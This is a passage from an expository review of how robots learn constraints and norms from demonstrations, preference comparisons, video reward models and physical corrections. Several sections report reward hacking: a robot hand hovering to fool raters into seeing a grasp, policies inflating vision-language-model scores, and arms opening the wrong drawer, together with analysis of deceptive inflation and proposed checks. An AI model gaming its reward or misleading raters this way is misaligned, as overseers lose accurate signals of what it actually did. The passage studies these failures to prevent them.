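The first figure favours KCL, because it measures compliance with a limit that KCL had inferred and planned for. However, that limit was within about 3 cm of the true one, and KCL also avoided the obstacle most often. K-VIL's driving results show the difference between avoiding a collision and giving as much room as the demonstrator did. MBIRL's poor results suggest that a reward without hard limits is a weak substitute for a prohibition, but MBIRL also predicted motion less accurately than KCL in the first two tasks.

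On real robots, KCL succeeded in all 26 trials across five tasks. This is encouraging, but a robot that fails one time in ten would still succeed in all 26 trials about 6 percent of the time. One task was to carry a cup around an obstacle without tilting it more than 30 degrees. Two others, pouring from a cup and placing a hammer on a shelf, used videos of a person's own movements. In the pouring task, the cup has to stay roughly upright before and after pouring but not during it, so KCL also inferred when each stage began.

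The stages can be hard to identify. In a simulated knot-tying task, KCL ranked the correct sequence of stages above two false ones, but it fitted less than 1 percent better than the runner-up. Tracking errors also make the learned limits less accurate. Random errors of 5 cm in the tracked points led to an error of about 7 cm in the clearance. Gaps mattered less, and deleting half of the observations in a driving video changed the learned clearances by less than 1 cm.

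Human judgement enters KCL through the demonstrations and the kinds of limit that the researchers let it learn, not through language. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) loosens the restriction on kinds of limit by using a neural network that can represent a forbidden region of any shape. The method makes small changes to the expert's actions, simulates the results in a learned world model, and keeps the variants that would have earned more reward. If the expert's behaviour was the best allowed and the simulation is accurate, each of these variants must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it.

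On five simulated robots, this method reduced violations by 35 to 97 percent compared with an earlier one. It used only expert recordings, whereas the earlier method also needed 200,000 recorded steps from policies that might break the rule. However, the new method must be given the reward.

### Seven videos and 60,000 ratings

A robot that has learned to keep a cup half a metre from one object has not learned that water damages electronics, so it has no reason to keep the cup away from a tablet. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by replacing the sharp distance limit with a degree of risk that depends on which two objects are involved and how far apart they are.

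The video data consist of seven recordings, each up to two minutes long, of one person moving objects around a table. A program measured the distance between the held object and whatever lay on the straight line from the start of the movement to its end. From these distances, a network learned how often a particular pair of objects comes closer than a given distance d when someone is handling them safely.

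The second part is a prior, an estimate made before looking at any distances. It comes from language. ChatGPT 5 listed 338 household objects and rated about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), with a reason such as spillage or electrocution. A vision model matches what the camera sees to the nearest object on the list. Bayes' rule combines the two parts:

P(safe | closer than d) = P(closer than d | safe) × P(safe) / P(closer than d)

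All four probabilities are for a particular pair of objects. Measuring the denominator would require unsafe footage, so Chen and colleagues drop it. They assume that, without a task or concern for safety, the distance between two objects does not depend on what they are.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the videos show a cup within 30 cm of a laptop 20 percent of the time and within 30 cm of a notebook 60 percent of the time, and that the priors are 0.2 for the laptop and 0.9 for the notebook. Multiplying each frequency by its prior gives 0.04 for the laptop and 0.54 for the notebook. Chen and colleagues weaken the prior as distance grows, which raises these figures slightly to 0.06 and 0.55. Their robot tests used a cut-off of 0.1, so the robot would have to stay more than 30 cm from the laptop but could pass closer to the notebook.

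Without the prior, the system would have little information about objects unlike those in the seven videos. Chen and colleagues call the prior the main source of generalisation, and their example images include a keyboard and a box cutter that never appeared in the human demonstrations. They also say the combination matches human judgement better than either part alone, but their evidence is the example images, as they report no score for the system without the prior.

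An experiment compared the full system with vision-language models working alone. Seventeen people ranked videos of a cup approaching different places in two scenes. The system agreed with them on the safest and riskiest option in both. The slower "thinking" versions of ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 also agreed every time in the kitchen scene, but often disagreed in the scene where the cup approached different shelves. But these models were given only the first and last frame of each video, while the system used 20 frames.

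In a second test, 14 people rated how risky a robot's movements were in 16 situations. They gave one of the two best ratings to 88 percent of the system's paths and 85 percent of the paths a person steered. Two policies trained to copy about 30 careful demonstrations got those ratings less than 15 percent of the time. The system also used a conventional path planner, which may account for some of the difference.

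### Habit, convenience and taste

The figure of 1 in 91 million is the chance that 20 walkers would all miss the rug by luck. It is not evidence against other reasons they may have shared, such as muddy shoes, a dislike of how the rug feels or a habit of following a familiar path. If all 20 recordings show the same person, they are much weaker evidence than recordings of 20 different people.

The method also cannot distinguish what an agent must not do from what it is unable to do. In an example from Scobee and Sastry, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and never accelerates harder than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both count as constraints. A car with a better engine should obey the speed limit and ignore the acceleration limit, but the recordings do not show which limit is legal and which is mechanical.

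Chen and colleagues' videos have a similar problem. After a demonstrator moved a cup around a stuffed penguin, the system rated penguins as risky for cups. The demonstrator may have reasonably wanted to keep the toy dry, but had been told to move one object around another in a natural, non-risky way, so the detour may show little more than obedience.

Researchers have tried several ways to separate rules from preferences. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) point out that if a constraint is treated as one more penalty in the reward, nobody can tell whether a person took a detour to avoid the penalty or because the detour was better in itself. They therefore assume that the rest of the reward is known. This makes the problem solvable, but any preference the designer leaves out can then look like a prohibition.

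Qiu and colleagues relaxed this assumption in one test by giving KCL three possible costs. KCL put most of the weight on the right one, and its clearance error stayed at about 1 cm. The test was fairly easy because the right cost was among the three.

Another approach is to record people both with and without the forbidden region in their way. Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025) do this in *DEMONSTRATE* because they consider inferring preferences and limits together difficult and often ambiguous. The recordings without the region in the way show what people prefer when the limit doesn't affect them, and the others show what the limit changes. (The system also uses written task descriptions to apply what it learns to new tasks.) But whoever collects the recordings must already know roughly where the forbidden region is.

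*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) instead uses several tasks that share one set of rules. A kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is serving food or clearing the table, while many habits belong to only one of those jobs. In the rug example, people who avoid the rug when carrying a cup but cross it to water a plant show that the rug itself is not forbidden. Kim and colleagues prove that enough different experts can identify the constraint exactly, but the number required is very large, such as 400 distinct expert policies for a room with 100 squares and four possible moves.

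A habit that a household keeps in every task, such as not stepping on a rug, would look like a rule. To find out whether it is one, somebody would have to step on the rug and see whether anyone objects.

### Prohibitions that leave no trace

If nobody has a reason to do something, recordings cannot show whether it is forbidden. Suppose every route over the rug is worse than the others by three units of reward. Even without a rule, there is about a 24 percent chance that twenty walkers would all avoid the rug. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the rules banned a diagonal move away from the goal, but the algorithm never inferred this ban because hardly anyone would have made the move anyway.

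Chou and colleagues prove a related limit. They look for more efficient paths that the demonstrator could have taken, and infer that each of them must enter a forbidden region somewhere. A path that goes deep into the region also crosses its edge, so this inference cannot show whether the middle is forbidden too. They can identify places as forbidden with certainty only within one time step's movement of the edge. On a grid of 25 squares there are about 34 million possible forbidden regions. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256, and reasoning about more efficient paths reduced them to three, which no further task could have told apart.

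Better-chosen demonstrations can help near the boundary. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) pick start and finish points for which the shortest path should follow the least certain part of the boundary. With a simulated quadcopter, this method classified 99.2 percent of sampled positions correctly, compared with 94.2 percent for randomly chosen start and finish points.

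However, an ordinary person has no reason to pour water into a laptop, whatever start and finish are chosen. Zhang, Chou and Chiu's simulated variants would not include it either, since it earns no extra reward. The missing prohibition does little harm while the robot's task stays the same, because the robot has no reason to do it either. But if someone asks the robot to empty the cup as quickly as possible and the laptop is closer than the sink, the robot could pour the water into the laptop.

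A designer could forbid everything the demonstrators did not do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of this by Lindner and colleagues, who allow only behaviour that amounts to a mixture of the demonstrated policies. This method doesn't require knowledge of the demonstrators' reward, but a robot trained this way may do very badly at new tasks. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, look for a compromise by scoring each action on both expected reward and estimated safety.

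### Careless demonstrators

A single careless person can cause the opposite error. If 19 walkers avoid the rug and one cuts across it, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm cannot forbid the whole rug, because a prohibition may not exclude any path in the recordings. This discards good evidence. If people obeyed the rule 95 percent of the time, those 20 recordings would still be about a million times as likely as they would be without a rule. Scobee and Sastry left rules that allow occasional violations to future work.

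KCL allows for imperfect paths, but the limits it infers must hold in every frame. If two people carry a cup past a laptop at 50 cm and a third passes at 10 cm, the minimum clearance it infers for all three can be at most 10 cm. Common violations are a worse problem, because if recordings showed drivers doing 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, KCL could not infer the real limit.

Chou and colleagues use probabilities to handle people who choose poor routes. In a driving simulator, they assumed that human drivers' paths might be up to about 10 percent worse than necessary. They treated any path more than 10 percent better than the driver's as certainly forbidden, and a path 5 percent better as forbidden with a probability of one half. As they had expected, their error was larger than in their other experiments. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, by McPherson,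 Stocking and Sastry (2021), covers actions with uncertain outcomes, and estimates both the constraint and how much risk the demonstrator tolerates.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough training, a robot can be about as safe as its teacher while earning at least as much reward. They do not prove that it will be any safer, so if the teacher breaks a plate every week, the robot may too.

A designer may not want some prohibitions to depend on demonstrators at all. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that infers the task from demonstrations but takes the safety rules as given and enforces them throughout learning. For example, an underwater robot could learn from earlier missions to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, while a rule someone wrote keeps it away from the coral.

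## Choosing the better of two video clips: the simulated backflip and the false grasp

Behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and constraint inference all start from recordings of somebody doing the task acceptably. Nobody can make such a recording of a backflip by Hopper, a simulated robot that consists of one jointed leg, but almost anyone can watch two clips of Hopper and tell which looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on these choices, which researchers call preference comparisons.

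Comparisons also come closer than demonstrations to the injunctive norm, because people pick what they approve of. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) reports that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do, so a car that copied their driving would be bolder than they want.

### How choices become a reward

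The method is a loop with four steps, which run at the same time.

1. The agent acts in its simulated world, at first more or less at random.
2. A program picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better one, calls it a tie or clicks "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
3. Training adjusts a neural network, the reward network, until its scores fit the choices collected so far.
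4. The agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward network. This changes its behaviour, which supplies new clips for step 2.

People judge less than 1 percent of what the agent does, and the reward network scores everything.

To fit the network, Christiano and colleagues add up its scores over each clip and turn the two totals, R₁ and R₂, into a predicted choice:

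P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the noisily rational model from the study of taxi drivers, applied to a choice between two clips. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −[ μ₁ log P(person prefers clip 1) + μ₂ log P(person prefers clip 2) ]

where μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person picked clip 1, the reverse if they picked clip 2, and both are ½ for a tie.

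Suppose the totals are 3 and 1. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 20.1 / 22.8, or 88 percent. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13, and training widens the gap only slightly. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes to narrow the gap about seven times as strongly. Totals of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

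Comparing two clips can answer some questions that footage of good behaviour can't. In the house where every desk had a laptop on it, no recording could show whether people were protecting the desks or the laptops. A designer could simulate a robot carrying a cup over an empty desk and over a laptop on a bed, then ask people which clip is better.

The size of the learned difference is less reliable than its direction, because it depends on how consistently people choose, not on how much worse one outcome is. Nearly everyone prefers a clip with no spill to one in which a drop of tea lands on the desk, or to one in which hot tea lands on the sleeper. Both sets of answers imply a large gap in scores, but neither shows that scalding is thousands of times worse. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. This is sensible because raters make mistakes,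 but it limits the predicted preference to 95 percent, and beyond a certain point more unanimous answers hardly change the scores.

### The backflip and the benchmarks

Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, reports that the robot meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand. The formula worked, but they found the resulting backflip much less elegant.

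The backflip has no official score, so the main tests used tasks that do have one and hid it from the agent. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with about 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained directly on the score. Answers from people ranged from half as useful to just as useful as answers computed from the score. They were more useful in one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the raters had been asked to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

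Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal in most of them, but the Qbert agent never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the real score. Each human-rated result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

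The agent received no language, but the raters had written instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen", with a list of what was good and bad in each task. Enduro had two versions of the instructions, one favouring passing as many cars as possible and the other favouring staying level with the traffic. An agent trained on about 1,300 comparisons made under the second version stayed almost exactly even with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background confused it. The game and the algorithm were the same for both versions, so the norm of keeping pace with traffic came entirely from what the raters had agreed to count as good.

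The instructions also told raters to judge only what they saw in the clip, which excludes harm that comes later. If a robot leaves a cup on the edge of a table and the cup falls ten seconds afterwards, a two-second clip of the robot letting go looks fine. Raters also can't judge harm that a camera doesn't register. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large motor forces, but Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because raters cannot see force. Similarly, a household robot trained on silent clips would have trouble learning to keep its motors quiet near someone sleeping.

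The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the reward network stayed fixed while the agent changed. A Pong agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and the rallies went on endlessly.

### The false grasp

In another of the team's experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The raters, who saw a flat image from one angle, preferred these clips.

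The false grasp follows from what the reward network learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0. Suppose also that a grasp and a hovering hand look identical from this camera, and that the rater thinks there is a 70 percent chance that such an image shows a real grasp. The rater's choices will then give both behaviours a score of 0.7. Even if the reward network receives the exact position of the hand, those choices won't train it to use that information.

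| Behaviour | True value | Score the agent trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp (works 60% of the time, otherwise visibly fails) | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| Hover in front of the object (always works) | 0 | 0.70 |

Reinforcement learning leads the robot to hover. A warier rater would not prevent this, because with a belief of 10 percent hovering still scores higher, at 0.10 against 0.06. The robot can learn to hover just by trying many movements and keeping those that score well, which requires no notion of a rater and no intention to mislead.

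Someone had to notice the trick before OpenAI could fix it, which it did by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth. With the lines, hovering no longer looks like grasping, so its score falls towards its true value of 0.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse the general case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If raters see everything and choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every possible run up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. If raters see only part of the scene, they judge each clip by the total reward they expect given what they see. Standard training then favours the policy that looks best to them on average, even if another is actually better.

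They prove that if this policy differs from the truly best one, and neither is optimal by the other's standard, it must have at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, in which the policy makes raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy, as with the hovering hand. The other is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, a robot might spill some of a full cup by tilting it towards the camera to show that it hasn't spilled any. The proof assumes that the same situation always produces the same image.

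A designer who knows what raters can see, and what they believe about what they can't see, could account for both in training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations with artificial raters, and it led to the best policy in three of them. It would not correct the false grasp if this camera were the only source of information. From the raters' choices, the designer could learn only an average of the values of grasping and hovering. Many pairs of values have the same average, so a second camera would be more useful.

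### Which two clips to show

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and much less if the answer is predictable. If the reward network predicts a choice with well-founded 99 percent confidence, the answer carries 0.08 bits on average. Suppose a designer has 1,024 candidate reward functions. Finding the right one takes ten questions if every answer rules out half of those remaining, but 66 if every answer rules out only a tenth.

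In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program generate pairs of simulated drives for a person to compare. As in the highway experiment, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the program has to learn the weights. Each possible set of weights is a point in a space. If the person prefers drive A to drive B, the right weights probably lie on one side of a boundary through that space, so the program treats the points on the other side as less likely. It looks for the two drives whose comparison is expected to remove the most volume in this way. It computes new drives that a real car could perform among other moving cars, rather than choosing them from a library of recordings.

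In the driving simulations, this method found the desired reward faster than asking questions without such planning or choosing among ready-made drives. Sadigh and colleagues then tested it with real people, and the learned rewards were similar across participants. The participants may have shared norms of good driving, or the chosen features may have been too coarse to capture their differences.

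The question that is most informative in theory can be a bad one to ask a person. If a program has estimated that someone prefers to stay about 20 metres behind the car in front, it may ask them to compare 19.9 metres with 20.1. Nobody can see that difference in a clip, so people will guess, and their answers will be hard to predict but carry no information about what they prefer. Christiano and colleagues used a rougher rule, training three reward networks on different samples of the data and asking about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than picking clips at random.

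The choice of features limits what such a program can learn, as it did in the highway experiment. A method that only picks clips from the agent's past behaviour also cannot collect human judgments about things the agent has never done, such as swinging a cup over a sleeper.

### Comparisons for real robots

Recording each clip on a real robot takes time and wears down the hardware, and somebody has to reset the scene. Some methods also need pairs of attempts made under the same conditions, which *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as infeasible outside the laboratory. Its method instead uses moments when a person takes over the controls.

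Much recent work saves human time by having a vision-language model choose the better clip. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025), such a model labels pairs of recorded clips, and the policy trains directly on the labels, without a reward network. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a real Sawyer robot arm, for which they recorded 100 attempts by remote control. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about 10 hours, or 3.6 seconds each. Christiano's human raters took three to five seconds, so the model saves human labour more than it speeds up labelling. The paper warns that the model may hallucinate and mislabel clips.

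These models also give no preference when two clips look too similar, much as people click "can't tell". *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore picks pairs that are both informative and easy to tell apart. Early in training, before there is much worth comparing, the robot learns from a reward that the vision-language model wrote. The method averaged 88.9 percent success on benchmark tasks, 23.3 percentage points more than the alternatives. It also learned three tasks entirely on a real two-armed robot, Mobile ALOHA.

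Language enters both methods through the model that judges the clips. Human approval now reaches the robot indirectly, through whatever that model learned in training about what a good attempt looks like. This may be close enough for folding a towel, but for norms it brings back the weaknesses that EgoNormia and NormAct found in such models.

### Models that score any robot's video

A reward network like Hopper's works for one task. Researchers have since trained general-purpose video reward models, which take a video of a robot and a written instruction and score how well the robot is carrying out the instruction. These models depend on language because only the instruction specifies the task, and *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording the instruction can change the score for the same video.

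General-purpose vision-language models are risky to use as scorers without further training. In examples from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was holding a toy monkey above a towel and had not clearly put it down, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as asked. When GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the reward in *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots failed mainly by finding behaviour that raised the score without solving the task. Incomplete views of an object repeatedly caused errors, as they did for the raters of the false grasp.

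In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a specialised model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Robometer starts from an existing vision-language model and learns from two main signals. It predicts how far along the task is in successful recordings, with the target rising steadily from 0 to 1, and it picks which of two videos shows an instruction being carried out better. The researchers paired a successful attempt with a failed one, a video of the right task with one of a different task, or a normal video with one they had partly run backwards, so the better video was known without anyone comparing them by eye.

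The comparisons made a large difference. Liang and colleagues measured how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A version trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64. An earlier model, RoboReward-4B, scored 0.50.

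These figures come from 976 new recordings made at three institutions. The recordings cover six kinds of body, including human hands, and three were not in Robometer's training data. So Robometer transfers to new robots and scenes, though not perfectly. On another collection of robot failures, its ranking score was 0.44, and extra training on that collection raised the score to about 0.80.

When used as the reward for training a real robot arm, Robometer raised success on one task from 20 to 85 percent in at most 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55 percent for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it reached 70 percent, while RoboReward stayed at 20. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Liang and colleagues say Robometer cannot detect contact forces or how firmly a gripper holds something, and that they did not train it to recognise dangerous states.

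It also measures whether the robot completes the task far more than how considerately it acts. The researchers' method of building pairs does not favour a robot that goes around the bed over one that swings the cup across the sleeper's face. A human rater choosing between two clips, as in the Hopper experiment, could have expressed that preference in a few seconds.

### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that the usual checks on reward models miss. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several, using Robometer to supply the reward. The arm succeeded 10.2 percentage points more often, but it also failed by opening the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. When the reward came instead from the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures were almost unchanged.

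Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer slightly lower on average than opening the right one, but far higher than the typical failure, in which the arm achieves little. In theory, training with a penalty for straying from the original policy multiplies each attempt's frequency by an exponential of its reward. The table applies this rule to the experiment's average scores, multiplying each outcome's share by exp(2 × score) and rescaling the shares to add up to 100. The 2, which sets how strongly training favors higher scores, is chosen for illustration.

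| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Share by the rule | Share measured after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failures | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

Both kinds of opened drawer become more common, and attempts that open nothing become rarer. A developer who tracked only the success rate would be pleased. Robometer also does well on the usual accuracy test, because most failures are attempts that open nothing, which it scores correctly.

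The policies behaved the same way on a real arm. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials before training and in 24.2 percent after training against Robometer. Training against RoboReward caused a similar increase in simulation. In the false grasp, the image lacked the information the rater needed, whereas here the cameras clearly showed which drawer was open. Robometer identified the task as opening a drawer without identifying which one, so extra depth cues would not help. In a shared kitchen, the same error would make a robot fetch somebody else's cup.

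Luo and colleagues propose a check that developers can run before training. A developer runs the untrained policy a few hundred times, has a person or a simulator label the outcomes, and compares the average score of wrong-object attempts with that of the attempts they could replace. If the wrong-object attempts score higher on average, training will probably make them more common. This prediction was right in all nine of their studies, including seven in which they made it before training. In simulation, they could also repair the reward by putting every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place, rendering the scene again and scoring the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials and succeeded about as often as those trained on Robometer's ordinary scores.

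## Correcting a robot by pushing it or taking over

People who compare clips of a robot judge movements it has already finished. Someone standing next to it can step in while it is still moving, by pushing its arm or taking over the controls. Like a choice between clips, a push reflects what the person approves of.

Many robot arms that work near people use impedance control, in which the motors act like a spring tying the arm to its planned path. The arm yields to a push and then returns to that path. If it is carrying a mug too high above a table, a person has to keep pushing it down until the mug arrives. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) observe in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong. Their robot uses the push to revise its objective, then replans the rest of the movement.

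### From a push to new weights

As in the highway experiment, the objective is a weighted sum of features. The cost of a path is θ · Φ(path). Φ(path) adds up each feature along the path, such as the cup's height at every moment, and θ holds the weights the robot has to learn. The update follows in four steps.

1. The robot estimates the path the person wants. It shifts the planned path at the moment of the push and spreads the shift over the moments before and after, keeping both ends fixed.
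2. It assumes that the person is noisily rational, and so tends to choose corrections that lower the cost without much effort. After an approximation that replaces the sum over all other possible paths, the probability of the correction is proportional to exp(−θ · [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)] − effort).
3. It assumes that the right weights are probably near the current ones, with a probability proportional to exp(−‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α).
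4. It multiplies the two probabilities and looks for the weights that make the product largest. The effort does not depend on θ, so it drops out. Taking the logarithm and setting its slope to zero gives −[Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)] − (θ − θ_old)/α = 0.

Rearranging the last line gives the update:

θ_new = θ_old − α [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)]

The number α sets how far one push can move the weights. If the push lowers the total for some feature, that feature becomes more costly. (Bajcsy and colleagues work with rewards, so their version has a plus sign.)

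Suppose a robot lowers a cup from a shelf to a table 60 cm below in four time steps. Its cost function combines the sum of the squared step lengths, with a fixed weight of 1, and the total height in metres, with a weight of 0. The path that minimizes this cost is a straight line. After the first step, a person pushes the cup down by 15 cm.

| Time step | Planned height | Corrected height | Replanned height |
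|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 cm | 60 cm | 60 cm |
| 1 | 45 cm | 30 cm | 34 cm |
| 2 | 30 cm | 20 cm | 15 cm |
| 3 | 15 cm | 10 cm | 4 cm |
| 4 | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |

The total height falls from 1.50 to 1.20 metres. With α = 0.5, the new weight on height is 0 − 0.5 × (1.20 − 1.50) = 0.15. The last column shows the path that minimises the squared steps plus 0.15 times the total height. For the rest of the trip, the cup travels lower than the push alone would have put it.

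The new weight can also apply to places the person never touched. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, point out that a robot corrected towards one table will also move closer to a second table. In one of their simulations, a robot learned to keep coffee away from a laptop after four corrections, while a robot that only bent its path with each push, without changing any weights, needed more corrections.

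### Ten people and a robot arm

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup, and the participants had to get the arm to keep the cup upright, close to the table or away from a laptop. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control alone. The researchers balanced the order of the two robots across the group.

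The researchers chose the right behaviour for each task, showed it to the participants, and asked them to get the robot to do it with as little pushing as possible. They measured the total force, the time spent pushing and how far the robot's path departed from the one shown. The learning robot did significantly better on all three measures. On seven-point scales where higher is better, participants rated it 5.10 against 1.70 for understanding what the person wanted, 5.10 against 1.25 for needing little correction, and 4.80 against 1.80 for collaboration. They did not find it more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

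These results show that people can pass on a standard by pushing the robot. The researchers supplied the standards, so the results don't show which ones people would choose to pass on. The tasks were also easy to learn from, since only one weight could change in each.

With more features, a push can change one by accident, as when someone pressing a cup down towards the table also tilts it. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a version that updates only the feature the push changed most, and compared it with the original in a study of 12 people. When both the height and the tilt were wrong at the start, the new version learned more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it disturbed the tilt less but learned the height less well. People used about the same amount of time and force with both versions.

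### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

Updating one feature at a time cannot help if the right feature is missing. Suppose the robot in the example has learned a weight of 0.15 on height but has no feature for tilt. The person is happy with the height and twists the gripper to straighten the cup, which happens to raise the total height by 0.2 metres. The update can only change the weight on height, which drops to 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. On the next trip the cup passes the halfway point at 25 cm instead of 15 cm, and it is still tilted.

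*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes people pushing a real robot arm to keep a mug upright. When the robot's model included only distance to the table, it learned the wrong weights from these pushes and moved in an oscillating path.

Their remedy is to estimate whether any known feature explains the push. The robot calculates the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, u:

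β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of joint forces that make up a push, and λ is how strongly the person is assumed to avoid effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes more or less straight down, so their push is nearly equal to the smallest one that would have lowered the cup as much, and β is high. With invented numbers, their squared effort might be 10 when 9 would have been enough, a gap of 1. Someone who twists the gripper just as hard changes the height only slightly, and a squared effort of 2 would have been enough for that change. The gap is then 8, and β is an eighth as large.

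To interpret β, Bobu and colleagues first recorded pushes from 12 people whose purpose they knew. From these they learned which values are typical when the robot has the relevant feature and which when it does not. The robot can then estimate the probability p that a known feature explains a new push, and it scales the update accordingly:

θ_new = θ_old − α p [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)]

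If p is 0.1 for the twist in the example, the weight on height falls only from 0.15 to 0.14.

In another study with 12 people, this version came closer to the right behaviour than the original when the relevant feature was missing, and did about as well when it was present. Participants also reported less need to undo what the robot had wrongly learned. They did not feel that it understood the task any better, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a push about tilt learns nothing about tilt from it. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask for clarification.

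The check fails when a missing feature correlates with a known one. In a related test, 12 people guided the arm by hand to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. Some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was avoiding the laptop. Giving the robot many more features would make such mistakes harder to detect, because some combination of them would fit almost any single push.

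### Taking over the controls

A push works for small changes of path. If a robot is about to crush the box it is folding, an operator can take over its controls. In human-gated DAgger, a variant of the DAgger loop for training driving policies, the policy runs until a human supervisor decides to intervene. The supervisor steers the robot out of trouble and hands control back, and the supervisor's recorded actions become new training examples.

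*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combines such takeovers with reinforcement learning. Its vision-language-action model, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Language specifies the task, such as making an espresso, and the model also outputs its next sub-task as text, but the takeovers themselves contain no words.

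The robot attempts a task many times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. From these labels, a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for expected failure. An action counts as good if it brings success closer than the network had predicted. For example, if the network expects 50 more steps, and ten steps later it expects 30, the robot has made 20 steps of progress in ten, an advantage of +10. Each action is marked positive or negative depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold, and the policy trains on all the attempts with these marks. When the robot is in use, the policy receives the positive mark.

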